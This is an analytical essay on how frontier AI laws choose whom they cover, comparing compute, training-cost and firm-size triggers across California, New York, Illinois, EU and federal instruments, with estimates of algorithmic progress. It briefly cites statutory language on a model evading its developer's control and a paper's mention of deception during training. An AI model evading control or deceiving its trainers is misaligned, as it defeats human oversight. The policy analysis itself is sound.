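# Whether developer-level triggers outlast compute and training-cost thresholds in frontier AI regulation

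## Three ways a law can pick out frontier AI developers

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (the frontier) and the companies that build them, and it aims to prevent very large-scale harm. SB 53, a 2025 California statute, defines "catastrophic risk" in terms that New York and Illinois have since adopted almost word for word. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

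A law of this kind needs a trigger, the condition that decides which models or firms its duties apply to. Many firms, universities and hobbyists train or modify AI models, but very few of them could plausibly cause such an incident. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give reasons against writing the danger itself into the trigger, for example by covering any model able to help build a biological weapon. Researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous properties. A model may acquire them in the middle of training, when they are hardest to detect. And developers would have a reason not to look for these properties if they could escape regulation by not finding them.

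Legislators have mostly turned to proxies that are easier to measure than dangerous capability and tend to accompany it. The proxies in laws and bills are the computing power used to train a model, the money spent training it, and the size of the firm that trains it. A rough picture of how a developer makes a model helps explain what each proxy measures.

### How developers make and run a large model

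A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At first these numbers are random and the model produces nonsense. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program calculates how to change each parameter to make the correct tokens more likely, then adjusts them all slightly in that direction. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as nearly the entire internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

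The remaining stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score might reflect which of two answers people preferred, or whether code passed its tests.

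When lawmakers first proposed triggers based on computing power, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of training computation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, relied far more on reinforcement learning, a post-training method. By mid-2025, industry observers put the post-training share at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow.

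After training, people use the model, a stage engineers call inference. The parameters usually stay fixed, but every answer still takes computation because the model runs once for each token it writes. A model that reasons longer about a question writes more tokens and so uses more computation. A count of training computation doesn't include any of the computation used for inference.

The unit for all such counts is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

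training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The six comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only the active ones count. A model with one trillion parameters that uses all of them on every token, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is between the two figures that matter most in current law, 10^25 and 10^26.

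Both figures are total numbers of operations, but they are often confused with speeds because the similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips, if they could all run at full speed without interruption, would need about 116 days.

### Counting operations, money or the firm

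A compute threshold is a trigger set at a fixed amount of training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. A firm becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model, even if it has not finished or released the model.

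Early in the debate, Toner and Fist summarised a series of expert workshops on how the law might define frontier AI, and their summary explains the appeal of counting the operations used to train a model. For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, so new abilities are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Compute is also fairly easy to define and check. Toner and Fist did not think it would be enough on its own in the longer term, and they listed other measures that workshop participants had suggested: benchmark scores, the financial or energy cost of development, and how widely people use the model.

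A training-cost threshold takes up the financial suggestion. It is a trigger set at a fixed sum of money spent on training one model. Since the main expense is usually computation, cost and compute are close relatives:

compute cost of training = training compute × price per operation

If 10^18 operations cost one dollar, to take a round figure, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. A cost threshold of $100 million and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would then pick out the same models, but only until the price of compute changes.

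New York's original RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) applied to developers whose computing costs had passed both $5 million for any one frontier model and $100 million for all their frontier models together, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $5 million test was a training-cost threshold in the strict sense, while the $100 million test was closer to a measure of the firm because it covered all of those models. An amendment in March 2026 removed both tests before the law took effect. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had also included a cost test, set at $100 million for one model.

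A developer-level trigger depends on a property of the firm, such as its annual revenue or total spending on AI development, rather than on any individual model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many American financial institutions already face different rules depending on their size, whereas the rules for medicines apply to each drug, regardless of which company makes it.

A drafter who sets a threshold by firm size has to choose what to measure, over what period, and which companies count as one firm. The measure could be revenue or spending. A revenue test could miss a young company that spends billions on training before it earns much, and could include a large retailer that trains nothing. The period might be the last calendar year or something longer. The American laws and bills all count a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share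 an owner with it, so a firm cannot get under the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

A law can also use a joint trigger, which a developer meets only by passing both a model test and a firm-size test. The strictest duties in each of the American instruments below have joint triggers.

The trigger that decides whom a law covers is separate from the duties the law imposes. A law could use a compute threshold as its trigger but regulate the whole company, including its security and staff vetting. It could also select companies by size but regulate only their models.

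### What current laws and bills count

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules through June 2026, reports partial consensus on the broad outlines of frontier regulation but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope.

| Instrument | Model test (training compute) | Firm-size test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
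| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All are totals over 36 months | In the House; not enacted |

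The European threshold is the lowest by a factor of ten. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". It is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk and subject to additional duties, unless its provider can show that it does not belong in that class.

California, New York and Illinois all use the same numbers. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definitions nearly verbatim, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figures for the signed Illinois act. All three laws divide developers into two tiers. In New York, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the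 state within 72 hours. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 line but measures the firm mainly by its "AI-related development expenditures", which include development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. It also counts revenue, but the $50 million floor for the large tier is a tenth of the states' figure, and the firm has three years to reach it instead of one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce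 Department and be audited annually. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, a cosponsor describes its coverage as tied to substantial investment in AI research and development. That fairly describes the upper tiers, but the bill would not cover a company that spent $10 billion without ever starting a training run above 10^26 operations.

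SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions need updating. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

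The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a month later one of its sponsors was still pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would block states from imposing new obligations of the kind found in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those laws stand for now. After the November elections, *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Democratic victory had sunk Republican plans to override state AI laws from Washington.

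### The claim that firm size lasts longer

In a paper published in July 2025, before any of these American measures had become law, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier regulation should select companies rather than models. Part of their argument was that a trigger based on the company "will likely need to be changed much less frequently" than one based on the model, because the companies at the frontier and the amounts they spend are likely to change far less quickly than the models do. They expected that legislators might still have to adjust a company-based trigger as the industry developed.

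They also drafted sample wording. A "covered frontier developer" would be any individual or entity that had spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Covered research and development would mean work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. The sample contains no compute threshold, so its trigger is purely developer-level, unlike the joint triggers that American legislators later wrote. Its spending threshold is about three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers, which averages about $333 million a year.

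Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording "simply illustrative language". They note that the dollar amount could be different, and that the trigger could count only compute spending or combine it with a test of total research spending, requiring a firm to pass either test or both.

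## What it takes for one threshold to outlast another

Testing Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim about how often legislators will have to change a trigger requires defining what it means for a trigger to last. A trigger over-covers when it applies to models or firms that do not pose the risk the law targets, and under-covers when it misses those that do. It lasts if both errors stay small without anyone amending the law.

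A test of how long a threshold lasts has to count both the dangerous models it misses and the harmless ones it burdens. A law covering every model would never miss a dangerous one, and a law with its compute threshold at 10^40 FLOP would never burden a harmless one. If only that one error counted, neither law would ever need amending, even though both would be useless. The test also has to measure how long a threshold stays accurate without amendment, because a regulator who could revise the number every month could keep almost any trigger accurate.

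LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects historical cases in which a rule relied on a proxy and became ineffective or even counterproductive when circumstances or technology changed. Ball had already raised the same worry about compute in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he doubted that compute thresholds would prove "durably useful". Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the number will need revising. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold only as a filter for further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) went further and advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself. People still disagree about how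 quickly each kind of trigger goes wrong, and whether it ends up covering too much or too little.

### A moving target and a fixed one

Counting either error requires deciding what the law should cover. It could cover the current frontier, which moves as models improve, or a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A model with that ability is about as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, even if fifty better models exist by then.

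The European AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read this as a moving set of models, since drafters who meant the frontier on a particular date would have named the date. On that reading, the European Commission ought to raise the 10^25 threshold as the frontier advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, also uses a moving definition, based on a twelve-month window, but acknowledges that time-based thresholds have their own problems. California's definition of catastrophic risk seems more fixed, because it measures a model's danger in deaths and dollars of damage, regardless of how capable rival models are.

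A compute threshold meant to follow the frontier has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to stay at a fixed level of capability has to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute. Heim and Koessler add that regulators could keep the threshold where it is or raise it if models near it turn out to be harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. In their view, better algorithms therefore set only an upper limit on how fast a risk-based threshold should fall.

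### How fast a fixed line goes wrong

Three yearly rates are enough for a rough calculation. Let *a* be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. If *a* is 3, developers next year will need a third as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let *g* be the factor by which the largest training run grows each year, and *p* the factor by which the price of a FLOP falls each year.

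Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with C FLOP. After *t* years,

compute needed = C / a^t

The capability slips under a line at L FLOP when this amount equals L, which happens after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(a) years

Developers need fewer operations to reach the capability each year, and each operation gets cheaper. The cost therefore falls faster than the compute, by a factor of *a* × *p* a year.

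*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates of *a* from 3 to 60, and the table uses three values from that range. For the cost columns, the table sets *p* at 1.4, the rate of hardware improvement that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*a*) | Compute needed falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Cost falls to a tenth | Cost falls to a hundredth |
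|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 0.87 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 0.56 years | 0.52 years | 1.0 year |

If a dangerous capability first appeared in a training run of 10^26 FLOP, Europe's threshold of 10^25 would cover new models with that capability for between half a year and two years. After that, a developer could reach the capability with a run below the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 would leave no margin, so developers could do this immediately.

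Growth causes the opposite error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is 25 times smaller than the leader's, but grows just as fast, crosses any given compute threshold two years after the leader. Cheaper chips push even developers who never raise their budgets over the threshold. With *p* at 1.4, the same money buys ten times as much compute after about seven years.

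*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed given training-compute thresholds. It projects the world's total AI compute, assigns a share of it to training, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), with more models added each year than the year before. Applied retrospectively to 2020 to 2023, the method gave intervals that contained every observed count. The totals include models that would not be regulated. For instance, neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China. Still, the forecasts suggest that a threshold meant to cover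 a handful of models could cover dozens within a few years.

Whether covering all those extra models is a mistake depends on whether the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models or frontier models. With *a* at 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now will be equivalent to a run nine times as large at today's efficiency. If the target is dangerous models and legislators set the threshold at the right level, every model that crosses it later will be at least as capable, so covering those models is a mistake only if defences have improved in the meantime. The error in that case is that the threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute. If the target is the frontier, the largest runs stay well above the threshold, and the error is that it also covers a growing number of models behind the leaders. The usual complaints that compute thresholds catch too much and that they catch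 too little are both sound, but they mostly assume different targets.

A compute threshold can miss part of the frontier when capability comes from something other than a larger training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's o1, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

A training-cost threshold changes the balance of errors. The cost of the largest run grows by a factor of *g*/*p* a year, about 3.6 with the figures above, so the frontier outgrows a fixed cost threshold more slowly than a fixed compute threshold. California's legislators added the $100 million test to SB 1047 for roughly this reason, after critics objected that falling compute prices would bring in far more than frontier models. But as the table shows, a model of fixed capability falls below a cost threshold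 sooner than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips reduce the cost of training it but not the number of operations required.

The calculation is crude because it uses one value of *a* for every capability and model size, and assumes that all developers use the same methods. It also leaves out ways to gain capability other than a developer's own training run, such as training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or using more computation on each answer (inference-time scaling). Including those would mostly shorten the times in the table.

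### Who reaches a capability, and who reaches it first

Falling costs affect rich and poor developers differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as two conversions: money into computing operations, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and operations into performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. Both rates improve over time, which has two consequences.

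A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget, whatever its size, buys better performance each year.

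Their example has three developers (a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual) and a "Capability X" that appears above some level of performance. At the start none of them can reach it. The large investor can reach it after one round of improvement, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor is well past X and is discovering capabilities that nobody has seen before. If budgets stay constant, the delay between two developers follows from the cost columns of the table. A firm with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches X about three years after the leader if *a* is 3, and about one year after if *a* is 60.

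The access effect is why a fixed compute threshold comes to miss capable models, while the performance effect is the best reason to expect that watching the largest firms will keep working. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large compute investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". This oversight gives governments time to prepare defences after a dangerous capability is discovered and before it spreads.

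The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares every improvement, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Relaxing these assumptions can lengthen or shorten the largest firms' lead. These firms have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But they also sometimes publish a model's parameters, and thieves may steal them. Either can suddenly eliminate the lead.

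There is also a question about whether a lead in compute keeps producing a lead that matters. Gundlach and colleagues argue that it will not. They start from a standard scaling law for language models:

prediction error = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader whose spending grows 3.57 times a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 every year, with both benefiting from better chips and algorithms. In the scaling law it uses, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the error above a floor of 1.7. The gap between their models' errors widens at first, peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a leading budget, and then shrinks as both approach the floor. An older scaling law puts the peak at about ten years. The paper argues that the leader's advantage opens a temporary "governance window" when rules can target a few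 large organisations. The paper presents this result as less certain for models that learn by reinforcement or compete against one another, because these models do something other than imitate a fixed body of human text.

A year later, some of the same researchers qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the leader and the fixed-budget developer eventually closes. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. The success rate on a fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100 percent, so small developers eventually catch up. The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious limit, so the leader can stay ahead permanently on that measure. In chess, for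 example, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a bigger computer no longer helps an engine beat humans, though it may still help it beat other engines.

Some dangerous capabilities have a ceiling, like beating a chess champion. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvements matter much less, and many small developers may eventually reach that point. Other dangers have no such ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack, and the ability to adapt to defenders who also use AI. These depend on staying ahead. Even where the gap must eventually close, it can widen for years first, so the theorem is little help in predicting what a law passed today will face by 2030.

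### The argument in three premises

The case for developer-level triggers can now be put as an argument:

1. Fixed compute and training-cost lines lose their meaning as methods improve, runs grow and prices fall.
2. Measures of firm size keep their meaning, or lose it more slowly.
3. The largest firms remain the main source of frontier risk.

Therefore a developer-level trigger outlasts a compute or training-cost threshold.

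The argument fails without the premise about risk, which is easy to overlook. A law covering the ten largest supermarket chains would hardly ever need amending, but it wouldn't address the risks of frontier AI.

The claim that fixed lines lose their meaning would be wrong if *a* were close to 1 for the capabilities that matter, because progress would then be so slow that a dangerous capability would stay above the line for decades. The claim would also be weaker if most efficiency gains appeared only in very large runs. Fogelson and colleagues cite recent work finding that much algorithmic progress favours larger runs. If so, small runs would catch up more slowly than the formula implies. A fixed line could also keep its meaning by luck, if society's defences improved about as quickly as the algorithms.

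Even if fixed thresholds fail, a legislature could adopt one that moves. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold that automatically follows the largest training run, for example by staying a factor of ten below it. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. For a law aimed at the frontier, this would be a serious alternative to a test of firm size, and none of the three premises counts against it. But it would work poorly against a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability. With *g* at 5, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall outside the rule after about 1.4 years, even though better methods would by then have made it more capable than today's.

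How long a threshold based on firm size lasts depends on how spending and revenue change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. A single run could then exceed the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan used in their sample wording. If firms' total AI spending grows in step with their largest runs, a fixed spending threshold moves towards over-coverage as fast as a training-cost threshold. But it is less prone to under-coverage, because a firm that uses better algorithms to build the same model for less stays above the threshold unless it also cuts its total budget.

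How long a size test lasts also depends on the gap between the leading firms and everyone else. If the leaders spend fifty times as much as the next group, even a badly placed threshold will separate the two for years. But if firms are spread evenly along the scale, a few more will grow past the threshold each year. The premise would therefore be refuted if many ordinary companies passed the size threshold about as quickly as ordinary models pass 10^26 FLOP, or if frontier developers operated below the size threshold.

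DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model was among the most capable of early 2025, is the usual example of a frontier developer that a size test might miss. Bommasani and colleagues thought developer-level thresholds generally undesirable because small firms like it can matter. The premise that the largest firms remain the main source of frontier risk would also be weaker if such cases became common, or if dangerous capabilities reached small developers' models soon after first appearing. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that regulating the largest firms may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities "massively proliferate". They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate the dangers behind the frontier.

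The premises about fixed lines and about the largest firms are in tension. Faster algorithmic progress makes a compute threshold fail sooner, but it also lets small developers reach the same capabilities sooner. Anyone who rejects compute thresholds because efficiency is rising quickly therefore has to explain why the danger will stay with the largest firms. One answer is that the law is mainly meant to address the moving frontier, where new and poorly understood capabilities first appear. Another is that the largest firms will keep their best methods secret. As Pilz and colleagues note, OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. But such secrecy also slows the spread of capability to small training runs elsewhere, so a compute threshold works for longer.

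## Algorithmic efficiency and fixed compute lines

The premise that fixed lines lose their meaning depends largely on *a*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of *a* range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

### How researchers estimate the gain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how well models perform given the compute used to train them. The best-known attempt, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), uses data on hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. The researchers adjusted the formula so that the same parameters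 and text counted for more in later years, then calculated the yearly improvement that best fit the data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

This method wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho concedes that this assumption could have badly distorted the 2024 estimate. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argues that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The 2024 study also covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length.

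Other figures support a rate of about 3 times a year, but less strongly than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 from falling prices. The price estimate is based on what people pay to use open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it reflects the cost of running a model and is weak evidence about the cost of training one.

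Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know. Scher took training-compute figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases of AI models, and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through those models' compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

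For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. The slopes for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which shows how little data each line rests on. At one level, the line starts with Grok-3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with less than a tenth of the compute, on Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute for the capability it got, not because training had become ten times more efficient in a week. Still, when Scher removed Grok-3 and another very large model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

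A critic who debated the result with Scher online gave other reasons to think it was too high. Developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Part of newer models' scores also comes from reasoning at length when they are used, which training compute doesn't include. Scher accepted these limitations and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Both then forecast how much the compute needed to reach a particular score would fall over the next year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall. The critic expected about 13-fold, which is more than four times the historical rate, but thought this measure would overstate true progress.

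Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give a simpler comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about seven and a half months earlier, while using roughly a tenth of its training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. However, only the newer model was a reasoning model, and when Scher compared the two before post-training, their scores were very close.

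Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes post-training, is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. But Ho finds such rates hard to reconcile with how models have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At 10-fold a year, training should have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain this. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now spend billions of dollars on filtered, purpose-written and machine-generated text. If data is the main source of progress, "algorithmic" efficiency is a misleading name, but the effect on a compute threshold is the same.

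### Gains that appear only at large scale

The other explanation comes from experiments. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one ingredient of a training method, train the model again, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for some of the main innovations in language models, using very small models. Most ingredients reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the designs of the early 2010s, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for untested innovations, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the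 same period.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. One is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, to the Transformer, which processes the tokens of a passage together during training and underlies almost all current language models. The team trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other change is in how developers spend a growing compute budget. They put most of it into more parameters until researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that parameters and training text should increase in equal proportion.

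The total gain, extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of better hardware.

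The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on a trend continuing across another five orders of magnitude, and Ho is wary of relying on it too heavily. The experiments also leave out everything since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. But the basic finding has already changed how some economists model progress. The usual formula multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor that is the same for every developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that formula as refuted and sketches an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them.

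Small developers have apparently gained much less from algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the largest model builders saw efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while the smallest saw progress closer to that of hardware. This would slow the access effect, by which falling costs bring a capability within reach of more developers.

However, the small runs in these experiments are much smaller than those a law would treat as small. A run of 10^16 FLOP is ten billion times smaller than California's threshold. A company training at 10^25 FLOP is small compared with the leaders, but its run is hundreds of times larger than the 2023 run in the extrapolation, so it already gets nearly all the benefit of the Transformer. Newer methods would protect a compute threshold only if they worked much better at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25, and the experiments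 can't show whether such methods exist.

The finding also means that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. The apparent gain arises because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. A legislator who sets a compute threshold in 2025 needs the Transformer baseline, since every serious developer already uses Transformers. Much of the historical gain of 2.8 times a year may therefore be irrelevant to how quickly the compute needed for a capability first reached in 2025 will fall.

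Scher's measurements largely avoid this problem because they compare recent models with each other. At most score levels, the compute needed still fell by more than a factor of ten a year. These measurements have faults, most of which make progress look too fast, and they include models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. But the true rate would have to be far lower for a fixed compute line to last. Even if the compute needed only halves each year, the bottom of Ho's interval, it falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in 3.3 years. If progress continued until one consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

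### Counting the models above a line

Growing budgets push more models over a fixed compute threshold each year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many by dividing up the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest single training run. Epoch AI projects how much the leading developer will spend on hardware, how much computation each dollar will buy and how long the run will last. It then places other models below the largest run in roughly the proportions seen from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

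The median of the three scenarios assumes past trends continue, with the compute used in the largest training run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. The other two represent plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Hardware cost for the largest run in 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
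| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well despite their different starting points. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year. Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and treats all versions of one base model as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay this growth only briefly, because models above 10^27 FLOP are projected to appear about a year later and to pass 100 by 2030.

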